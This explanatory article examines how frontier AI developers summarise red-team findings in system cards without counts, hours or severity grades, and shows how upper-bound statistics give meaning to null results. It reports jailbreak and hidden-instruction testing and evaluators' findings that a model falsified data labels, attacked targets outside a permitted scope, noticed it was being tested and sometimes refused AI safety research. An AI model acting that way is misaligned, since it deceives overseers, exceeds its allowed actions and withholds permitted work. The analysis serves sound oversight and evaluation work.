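# Unquantified summaries of red-team findings in frontier model documentation

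## Red teaming and the documents that report it

Red teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output or reveal a dangerous ability. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their day) use both hired people and software to do this before a release. They then report the outcome in a system card, which some developers call a model card. This document is published with the model and describes its abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards. Some developers state how many people tested the model, how often the testers succeeded and how serious the results were. Others write an unquantified summary, a statement about red-team results such as "no meaningful uplift" or "no egregious concerns", with no counts, hours, rates or severity grades.

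The term "red teaming" comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Security professionals adopted it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a particular network or site, and AI developers took it from them. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts this history in its summary of a workshop on AI testing and notes that the meaning blurred along the way. To many people, an AI red team is a group that tries to break a model's defences. Others use the term for capability elicitation, which means finding out what a system can do. A developer's statement that red teaming "found no concerns" could therefore mean that the testers failed to get past the safeguards, or that they got past them and found nothing dangerous. CSET also points out that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot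 prove that none does.

### Who does the testing

Staff often red-team a model before outside experts do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that an internal team can make early observations and tell outsiders where to look, and that it may have to do all the testing where legal or intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o, a model that handles speech as well as text and images.

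Organisations also test models. METR and Apollo Research, two independent evaluation groups, ran their own assessments of GPT-4o, and governments test through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has described giving a CAISI team early access to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and act on websites; the team later red-teamed the released product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessors bring independence and special expertise but do not replace internal testing. In China, an even wider range of people is involved. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on interviews with 17 people in or near the work there, covers outsourced testers, engineers who take on red-teaming tasks, and product managers.

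In automated red teaming, a model or a set of templates writes the attacks, and sometimes a classifier grades the replies. Developers mix the methods. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with internal and external attempts to jailbreak it (get around its refusals) and new rounds of automated attacks.

The size of these efforts varies just as much. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by number of testers (fewer than 100, hundreds, or 1,000 or more) and separately by whether the testers were professional red-teamers, domain experts or crowdworkers. The statement "We red-teamed the model" could describe an exercise in any of these categories.

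### Open-ended probing, benchmarks and uplift trials

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, so the number of tasks is known in advance and readers can compare models' scores. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-4o on 172 hacking exercises from "capture the flag" competitions and gave it ten attempts at each. The model completed 19% of the high-school-level exercises, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones.

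In expert probing, testers get access to the model, some instructions and perhaps a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and then follow whatever looks promising instead of working through a set list. A tester may spend a day on one idea or try fifty in an afternoon. That freedom is the reason for using expert testers. Ahmad and colleagues value human testers most where a model has new abilities and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. But testers naturally produce a set of findings, and the number of attempts behind those findings depends on how someone decides to count them.

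An uplift trial measures how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Fortune (2025) explains OpenAI's phrase "novice uplift" as help that lets people with little scientific background develop dangerous weapons. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats using the internet, GPT-4o, or a special version of GPT-4o that never refused. The result of such a trial is a difference between groups, with a margin of error.

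The term "red teaming" can cover work that produces a score, a count of findings or a difference between groups. For example, in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used the heading "Red teaming for novice uplift" for a study in which contractors without biology training took two one-hour quizzes, one of them with the agent's help. When a document says only "red teaming" and gives no number, readers cannot tell which kind of result is missing.

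### How the reports developed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, set a pattern for reporting red teaming. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields from nuclear risk to education. It acknowledged that the testers leaned towards people with higher education and ties to English-speaking Western countries, that the work was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks", and that it had cherry-picked the examples shown. The card's "quantitative evaluations" were automated measurements of how likely the model was to produce forbidden content, while the experts' work came under "qualitative evaluations". There OpenAI listed the testers' fields and described its method, but did not say how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made.

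A few months later, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants listed system cards and collaborative red teaming among the steps that could reduce misperception between states, comparable to the data on troop movements that Cold War rivals exchanged. This is a demanding use for a system card, since the reader may be a rival with no other access to the facts.

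By the time of GPT-4o, in August 2024, OpenAI was publishing more about its external testers. It reported that 10 people took part in the first phase of testing, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two, between early March and late June, and it noted which version of the model each phase used. Its account of the external testing still did not give the hours testers worked or the number of attempts they made.

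Ahmad and colleagues described the general procedure in November 2024. OpenAI first picks testers suited to the risks it wants to examine, then decides which version of the model they will see. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do but not how the product will behave, while testers get the finished product only after users already have it. OpenAI then gives the testers instructions, an interface and a format for writing up findings, and its staff sort the findings and build repeatable tests from them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign covers a model at only one moment, is expensive and can harm the testers. They add that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge how dangerous an answer is.

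The paper is looser about publication. Developers "might choose to disclose" which versions they tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. These suggestions do not include hours, attempts, success rates or severity grades.

### From transcript to published sentence

Ahmad and colleagues mention that during red teaming of GPT-4o's speech abilities, the model occasionally and unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

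A finding starts as a transcript or recording. OpenAI usually asks testers to document each one with the conversation, a category, a risk level (low, medium or high, for instance) and notes on how they chose that level. At this stage nearly every number a reader could want exists or could be reconstructed, because the developer knows whom it invited and presumably has logs from which it could count sessions and hours. But the format has no obvious place for failed attempts, so the total number of attempts, the denominator for any success rate, can be recovered only from the logs.

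Staff then grade each example by deciding whether an existing policy covers it and whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, they write one or change the behaviour they want. For the voice finding, they adopted a rule that the model should use only its preset voices. Testers and the company may disagree about what is unsafe, and the ChatGPT agent card includes figures that show by how much. Sixteen testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs made 110 submissions that they believed unsafe and flagged 69 others for review. Of these 179, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, so at least 94 of the 110 did not. OpenAI did not state the thresholds in its account of the campaign. It wrote that each of the 16 was either patched or judged to be allowed content, but not how many were in each group.

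Staff turn red-team material into automated tests, and the published rates tend to come from those tests. After the voice finding, OpenAI built a classifier that ends the conversation when the voice strays from the approved one, and reported that it caught 100% of meaningful deviations in internal tests. That rate measures the classifier and doesn't show how often the model misbehaved in front of testers. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT agent on challenging prompts from its biology red-teamers and reported that the model's training alone produced a safe answer in 87.9% of cases. An attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, under a stated rule for what counts as success. The other 12.1% is not that rate for the campaign, because the prompts were selected for difficulty and the score left out the monitoring systems around the model.

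Red-team results now go into internal reports. OpenAI prepares a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The ChatGPT agent card contained what OpenAI called a "public summary" of the Safeguards Report, without details that might help attackers. Such details are information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could cause harm.

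OpenAI then decides whether to launch the model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, and the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it judges the associated risks "sufficiently minimized". The decision is yes or no, whatever counts and grades the reports contain. The voice finding was not subject to this decision because it fell outside the four categories that the framework tracked in 2024 (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy).

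In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that it had observed "rare instances" of the behaviour and that the remaining risk was "minimal". It gave the classifier's accuracy to two decimal places, but not the number of instances or the number of test conversations in which one could have occurred.

When a summary omits a figure, readers may supply one themselves. OpenAI's account of the biology campaign on ChatGPT agent does not include the hours worked by the sixteen specialists. It lists 40 hours of testing over two weeks for FAR.AI, a separate outside group. VentureBeat reported that the sixteen specialists had 40 hours, and credited them with seven universal exploits that OpenAI attributes to UK AISI.

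### An invented campaign

None of the cards discussed here includes all the figures along this path for one campaign, so the following example is invented. A developer gives 12 testers 40 hours each, 480 hours in all. They make 1,920 attempts, one every 15 minutes on average, and 48 succeed. Reviewers grade 41 of the successes as low severity, 7 as moderate and none as severe.

| Step | What the developer holds | What drops out |
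|---|---|---|
| Testing sessions | 12 testers, 480 hours, 1,920 attempts | Nothing yet |
| Written findings | 48 successes | Hours and the 1,872 failed attempts |
| Grading | 41 low, 7 moderate, 0 severe | Disagreements between testers and reviewers |
| Internal report and launch decision | 7 moderate findings, 0 severe | The 41 low-severity findings |
| System card | "Red teaming found no severe concerns" | The 7 moderate findings |

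The campaign's attack success rate is 48 out of 1,920, or 2.5%. Its severity breakdown, the number of findings at each grade of harm, is 41, 7 and 0. The campaign found no severe harm, which is a null result for that grade.

How reassuring that zero is depends on two further things. The first is the upper bound, the highest true rate that the result leaves plausible (here at 95% confidence), which falls as the number of attempts rises. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out when a null result is meaningful evidence. The second is whether these 12 people could have found a severe problem at all. The developer could check this with a positive control, by giving the same testers a model known to have the dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it.

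The published sentence is true, but it would also be true if two people had spent an afternoon on the model, or if 400 of the 1,920 attempts had succeeded at moderate severity.

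## What developers publish about their red teaming

Real system cards contain sentences much like the invented "Red teaming found no severe concerns." Few of those cards lack numbers altogether. Many contain precise scores for automated tests, and some contain exact counts from outside laboratories. For human red teaming, however, developers rarely publish how many testers took part, how long they worked or how many of their attempts failed.

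### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) has one paragraph on human red teaming. Specialist teams outside the model's development group do the testing and pass "high-level findings" back to that group. The paragraph concludes that the red teaming "covered potential issues outside of our strict policies, and found no egregious concerns".

Google does not give the number of teams, testers, hours or attempts, or the grades of any findings. The card says the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, but it does not state the thresholds, which Google's experts set. On general content safety, it says performance was "similar or improved" compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier model. It does not give the size of any change, so "similar" could include a small decline.

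Google's conclusion depends on the word "egregious", which it does not define. The word does not rule out moderate problems, and the reference to high-level findings suggests that the testers found something. Read strictly, "no egregious concerns" applies only to issues outside Google's written policies. For breaches of those policies, Google's only description is "similar or improved".

The card also has a table of five scores, which Google DeepMind labels as results of automated evaluations, "not human evaluation or red teaming". The scores are changes relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, including −3.1% for text safety, −2.3% for safety with images, and +0.1% for safety in several languages. The table gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how large these changes are in proportion. A three-point change would be large if the older model failed 4% of the time, but much smaller proportionally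 if it failed 40% of the time. Google's staff also checked the flagged content by hand and concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. They did not publish how many cases they checked or how many fell outside that description.

Google DeepMind based its assessment of Gemini 3 Flash's dangerous capabilities on tests of Gemini 3 Pro rather than of Flash itself. Pro had not reached any of the critical levels in the company's safety framework, and Google DeepMind reasoned that a less capable model was unlikely to reach them either. This reasoning is sensible for capabilities but would be poor for resistance to attack, because a model's refusals depend on its own training, and a weaker model may be easier to trick. Google did run human red teaming on Flash, but the model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach and safety policies.

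The scores in the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a February 2026 model, carry the same label, so they too come from automated tests. The company states on its *Frontier Safety* page that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and that the model cards summarise them. This statement covers tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy on severe risks. The Flash card's paragraph on human red teaming does not refer to a longer report.

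Google also does not always name the outsiders who test its models, so readers may not know whom to ask for missing counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained about this in his commentary on the Gemini 3 documents. He argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts that Google reports at release, even if their detailed reports came later. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, recorded that Google had said "external raters" took part in red teaming the Gemini app but had not identified them.

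An omission can also leave readers unsure whether a test happened. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, its model card came late and lacked details of red teaming. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that this suggested Google had not finished its safety testing before the release. He said it was also possible that Google had finished but had a new policy of withholding results until the model, which it was then calling a "preview", reached all its users. Readers could not tell from the card which explanation was correct, though the two would call for quite different responses from a regulator.

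### OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far longer and contains hundreds of figures, but its opening overview is mostly verbal. The overview describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, the launch summary, adds that Astra responds more safely to requests that came partly from "adversarial human red-teaming". To test this, OpenAI collected difficult requests from red-teamers and real users, ran them through both models and compared the answers. The comparison shows how Astra handles requests that people had already written, but does not measure how often those people would succeed if they made new attempts against Astra.

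Later in the card, OpenAI reports on "dedicated jailbreak testing by four private red-teaming organizations". It gives the result in one sentence, which begins "No jailbreaks that met these criteria were identified".

Here OpenAI publishes its criteria for assessing jailbreaks. It first checks whether a jailbreak gets the model to do things that its policies are meant to block. If it does, OpenAI tests how much ability the model has lost, since a jailbroken model sometimes gives worse answers. For cybersecurity, staff screen a jailbreak on part of ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known software vulnerabilities, and then run the full benchmark to decide the severity rating. OpenAI also says that testers used a special interface that showed them at which stage a safeguard had blocked an attempt, and that it asked them to submit their attacks so that staff could reproduce them.

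OpenAI's null result is more informative than "no egregious concerns", because a reader can tell roughly what would have counted as a finding. But the account omits the names of the four organisations, the number of people, the hours, the attempts and the near misses. A jailbreak that defeated the safeguards but left the model noticeably clumsier might not "meet these criteria", depending on how much lost ability OpenAI allowed, which it does not state. Such a jailbreak would then go unreported, so the reader cannot tell whether testers found none or thirty.

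OpenAI reports that its own automated search for jailbreaks found "no material regressions" on those it already knew about, and no successful benchmark exploits from systematic variations on them. Its searches for new techniques, however, "identified additional jailbreaks" that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place, but does not say how many jailbreaks it found or how serious the help was.

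OpenAI does give one measure of effort, estimating that a portion of its automated red teaming used 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or 1,000 such chips running for a little over eight days. The estimate covers only the computing that Astra did while under attack and excludes the models attacking it, so the full effort was larger. Readers cannot convert the figure into a number of attempts without knowing how much computing an average attempt used. OpenAI's internal attackers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which the outside organisations could not do through the ordinary product. This difference in access may explain why the internal search found new jailbreaks while the four organisations reported none that met the criteria. A difference in effort would explain it equally well, and nobody else can check without knowing how many hours the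 outside testers spent.

OpenAI reports how many people took part in other work described in the card. Its benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory work has 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve independent experts with PhDs answered the same questions, and OpenAI set a threshold at their 80th percentile (36.4%). Astra scored 48.44%. OpenAI also reports that 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders attended a two-day workshop on threats, and that 14 outside experts answered a survey about where to set thresholds. For the people who attacked the model, the card lists only four organisations, without a headcount. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o gave the number of external red-teamers in each phase of testing.

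### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its opening summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The word "new" makes this a relative claim. Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and it judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. Readers therefore also need the Fable 5 assessment to see the evidence for the claim. Google similarly relied on an earlier assessment for Gemini 3 Flash, and the strength of both companies' claims depends on the tests behind those earlier assessments.

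For Anthropic's most capable recent models, readers also need to know which version the testers attacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a null result for Fable may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's abilities.

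Anthropic's cards treat red teaming as an evaluation in its own right. The table of contents in one card has separate entries for a virology uplift trial, expert red teaming and red teaming with CAISI, all tied to ASL-4, one of the tiers in the company's safety policy. The automated and benchmark tests of biological ability run from page 122 to page 130. Expert red teaming starts on page 131, and the work with CAISI starts on page 132, where the next chapter also begins. A test that took experts days gets about as much room as one set of multiple-choice questions, although one page could hold every count that a reader needs.

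xAI divides its reporting in much the same place. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company explains how it measures resistance to jailbreaks. It applies a set of templates to requests and checks whether the model now answers requests "it previously would have refused". This is a clear rule for success, and it settles the denominator too, because only requests that the model refused at first can count. For people the description is looser. Third-party evaluators received "an early version of the checkpoint" and did "red-teaming of the refusal boundary" in a variety of domains, with a focus on catastrophic risk. The passage does not identify the evaluators or give their number, their hours or their attempts. The phrase "early version" also matters, because developers usually keep adjusting a model's refusals until release. The evaluators may have probed a boundary that had moved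 by the time the public met the model.

### Disclosures that include counts

Some of the most complete accounts of testing in the Astra card come from named outside groups. Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and sabotage in six red-team environments. OpenAI reports that Apollo tested for three days and, for two of them, had high-volume access to a version of the model whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 control runs where the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

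That paragraph gives the testing time, the number of attempts and successes, a comparison with an earlier model, a control condition and Apollo's own interpretation. In 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included remarks that it was being tested. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The paragraph does not give the number of Apollo staff, a severity grade for a falsified label or comparable counts for the other environments.

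UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the permitted scope of a simulated hacking exercise. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 60 of 499 samples (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. These counts let readers see the effect of a single change in the instructions. In the same list of UK AISI findings, OpenAI reports that the model refused to help with AI safety research in "very few instances", but gives no count.

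Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, supplied a rate with a denominator and a baseline. Its benchmark contains 1,810 curated attacks in which hidden instructions try to hijack the model. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in up to 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fixed, drawn from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release. People who were free to study Astra and adapt might have done better.

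SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards. They refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99%. OpenAI does not give the number of requests, so readers cannot tell how precise these percentages are. The percentages also do not measure severity. When SecureBio assessed the earlier model, it noted that the answers safeguards fail to block differ substantially in risk.

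Confidence intervals can make up for a missing denominator. OpenAI ran automatically written jailbreak prompts against its models without the usual safeguards and published a 95% interval beside each refusal rate. For severe requests about violence, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 48.3% of the time, with an interval from 43.2% to 53.3%. If the prompts were independent of one another, the usual formula gives the sample size as

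$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.483 \times 0.517}{0.0505^2} \approx 380,$$

where 0.0505 is half the width of the interval. So OpenAI probably used a few hundred prompts in that category. (Astra refused 98.3% of them.) Nobody can do the same for the four red-teaming organisations, because their result has no rate from which to start.

The hours that OpenAI gives for human-supervised work cover only successes. Its own experts, under strict orders not to help, set Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, and succeeded against an operating system within 12. OpenAI does not give the number of supervising experts, or the number of runs or targets on which Astra made no progress. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, did report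 failures. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in its main suite, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven hardest.

In one test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Sol, the older model, serves as a positive control, which makes Astra's zero more informative, but OpenAI's discussion gives only percentages, not the number of cases. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

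The clearest severity breakdown in the card comes from a replay of employee tasks, not from red teaming. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It defines grade 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 grade 3 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, and neither received a grade 4. Grades 1 and 2 were much more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra. The replay shows that a company can grade its findings and publish the count at each grade without helping attackers.

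Counts can mislead when the unit is unclear, and Kaur found an example in Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2% of them. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than harmful responses. If a prompt counted whenever any of its five responses was harmful, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. The rate per response matters because a user receives one response at a time.

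### The disclosures side by side

The table covers six of these exercises and the 2025 campaign by biology specialists on ChatGPT agent. The last column gives the term used to define what counts as a finding. In many summaries that term is "meaningful", but in the ones listed here it is usually another word.

| Exercise | Testers | Hours | Attempts | Successes | Severity | Baseline | Deciding term |
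|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, human red teaming | "Specialist teams", no number | No | No | No | "No egregious concerns" | Gemini 2.5 Flash, direction only | "Egregious", undefined |
| GPT-6 Astra, outside jailbreak testing | 4 organisations, no headcount | No | No | 0 that met the criteria | Method described, no counts | No | Two criteria, no cut-offs |
| GPT-6 Astra, automated jailbreak search | Software | 200,000 GPU-hours, a partial figure | No | "Additional jailbreaks", no number | No | No | "Material", undefined |
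| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research | No headcount | 3 days | 10,000 runs and 20,000 controls | 17 and 0 | No | GPT-5.6 Sol, 36 of 100 | A falsified data label |
| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI | No headcount | No | 499 and 500 | 60 and 2 | Examples, no grades | No | An attack outside the permitted scope |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Stock of past attacks | No | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 tries per scenario | 8.5% | No | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | A harmful action from a hidden instruction |
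| ChatGPT agent, biology specialists | 16 | No | 179 submissions, no failed attempts | 16 above the thresholds | One cut-off, no grades | No | Internal thresholds, not stated |

No row in the table is complete. The rows for open-ended testing by people have no entries for attempts or hours, and the one row with an exact headcount has no denominator. All the rows with denominators come from tests that a computer can repeat. This is partly because software logs every run, while human attempts are hard to count. Hours are easier to count, so that difficulty does not explain why they are missing too.

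### Words that decide the result

In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind says its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats looks for scenarios in which the model could give threat actors "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale". This wording ties "meaningful" to a consequence, which is more than most summaries do, but it sets no numerical threshold for meaningful uplift. Google calls its harm estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or empirical data, and uses them to set priorities.

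OpenAI uses "meaningful" in two ways in the Astra card. In its threat modelling, it considers how AI might provide "meaningful counterfactual uplift" along the whole path to a biological weapon. In an automated jailbreak test, it scores individual answers by whether they "could meaningfully facilitate harmful requests". OpenAI believes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a model could fail the jailbreak test many times without giving anyone meaningful uplift towards a weapon. When a summary uses "meaningful" without defining it, readers need to know which sense is intended.

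"Significant" is also used in two senses. When OpenAI writes that a drop in one score "is not statistically significant", the phrase has a technical meaning, and readers can ask for the test behind it. In the overview heading "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", the word may mean only "a lot". Both uses occur in one document full of statistics, so a reader could easily mistake the heading for a statistical claim.

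Google's "launch thresholds" and OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk are presumably exact standards that the developers have chosen not to publish. Readers learn whether a model passed or failed but not what the pass mark was, though an auditor with access could check the result. By contrast, an auditor could not check a claim that relies on the word "egregious" unless Google has a written definition of it.

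### Audits of the cards

Kaur reviewed nine public documents for harm rates with a yes-or-no outcome. Only one reported result had an exact numerator and denominator. No result came with the information needed to judge whether the attempts were independent or close copies of one another. Kaur believes laboratories already have most of the missing figures when they run an evaluation.

Two of the nine documents came from OpenAI (GPT-4 and GPT-4o), three from Anthropic (Claude 2, the Claude 3 family, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4), two from Google (the first Gemini models and Gemini 1.5) and two from Meta (Llama 2 and Llama 3). Kaur calls the review preliminary and reports it in a short passage of a paper about statistics, with a fuller audit to follow separately. Kaur does not explain there how the documents were chosen, how many reported results were examined or whether anyone else checked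 the coding. The passage also leaves out results without a yes-or-no outcome, such as the difference between two groups in an uplift trial. The finding fits the wording quoted above, but one person's preliminary reading of nine documents cannot establish how common the problem is.

The newest of the nine dates from May 2025, and reporting practice has changed since then. The Astra card alone has several results that would pass Kaur's test, including Apollo's 17 of 10,000 and UK AISI's 60 of 499, both from automated runs by outside evaluators. Neither has the information on independence that Kaur asks for. For example, OpenAI's summary does not give the number of distinct scenarios behind UK AISI's samples. If the 499 samples were repeats of five scenarios, they would be much less informative than samples from 499 different scenarios.

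*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compares how much seven developers report about tests for dangerous abilities. It covers one model from each: Claude 4 Opus, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, o3, Grok 3 and GLM-4. For biological and chemical risks, it rates Anthropic's reporting as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations and human and AI baselines over sixteen pages. It rates Google's reporting as moderately detailed and finds none from DeepSeek. Expert red teaming is one item in Anthropic's list, beside the benchmarks, so a high rating does not mean that the red teaming came with counts.

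Other reviews bear on red teaming only indirectly. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims, because the companies seldom explained why strong results on dangerous-capability tests should count as evidence of safety. Publishing more scores would not by itself fix this problem. His review is one critic's judgement and concerns capability evaluations in general. An October 2025 comparison of three model reports with STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, covered benchmarks and not red teaming. A January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing described how outside auditors with access to private company information could verify safety claims, but it did not tally what existing cards disclose.

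None of these reviews covers the cards of late 2026, such as those for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind now lists on its *Model cards* page. Kaur's sample and the Future of Life Institute's both omit Amazon's Nova models. Only the Institute's sample includes xAI, with a model that xAI has since replaced.

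## What a null result means without headcount and hours

The four outside organisations that found no qualifying jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra may have searched for an afternoon or a month. The longer people search without finding anything, the more a reader can conclude from their failure. Statisticians can calculate how much more from the number of trials alone.

### The highest rate a clean result allows

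Suppose that every attempt on a model has the same chance, $p$, of producing a severe result, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. A single attempt then finds nothing with probability $1-p$, and $n$ attempts all find nothing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

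$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

In the invented campaign, 12 testers made 1,920 attempts and found nothing severe. With $n = 1{,}920$, the bound is 0.156%, or about one attempt in 640. The true rate could be higher, but then the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published a shortcut called the "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It puts the bound at about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. For the invented campaign, 3/1,920 gives 0.156% again. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples above 30, and even at 20 it gives 15% when the exact bound is 14%. It fails for very small samples, giving 100% for three trials when the exact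 bound is 63%.

Eypasch and colleagues, surgeons in Cologne, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series had lost a limb or died because a surgeon had damaged a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which by the shortcut correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients. The surgeons thought that recommending an operation based on a single series like these was "premature or even irresponsible". They could calculate the bounds only because every series came with a count of patients.

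The rule is useful to anyone who expects others to attack the model later. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that when an event does not occur among $n$ patients, three cases among another $n$ are still quite possible. Similarly, a second team that made 1,920 attempts on the invented model could plausibly find three severe problems.

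The bound is easy to misuse because it is a worst case, not an estimate. A million attempts at a rate of 0.156% would produce about 1,560 severe results, but nobody should forecast that number from a test that found none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds in further calculations for the sake of caution may give misleading answers. It advises that it is better to "be candid than conservative", by combining the result with everything else that is known about the risk. A developer who relies on tests of an earlier, similar model is doing something like this, and can say so. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If a developer tests for ten kinds of harm and finds none, the ten true rates are very unlikely to all be at their upper bounds.

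### Attempts, testers and hours

In the invented campaign, a reader could take $n$ to be the number of attempts, testers or hours. Testers can be treated like attempts, so with $n = 12$ testers the bound is 22%. Even with a null result, about one in five similar people might find a severe problem if given 40 hours each.

If severe findings occur at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of none in 480 hours is $e^{-480\lambda}$. Setting this to 5% gives $\lambda = 0.0062$, or one finding per 160 hours.

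In a smaller campaign, three people might spend ten hours each on the same model, working at the same pace. If they also found nothing severe, the developer could write the same sentence, "Red teaming found no severe concerns".

| What the reader counts | 12 testers, 40 hours each | 3 testers, 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,920, bound 0.16% | 120, bound 2.5% |
| Testers | 12, bound 22% | 3, bound 63% |
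| Hours | 480, bound one find per 160 hours | 30, bound one find per 10 hours |

The smaller campaign, with a bound of 63%, excludes much less than the one with a bound of 22%, but this does not mean its model is more dangerous. With a 63% bound, a reader cannot rule out that most people with the right background would find something severe in a weekend.

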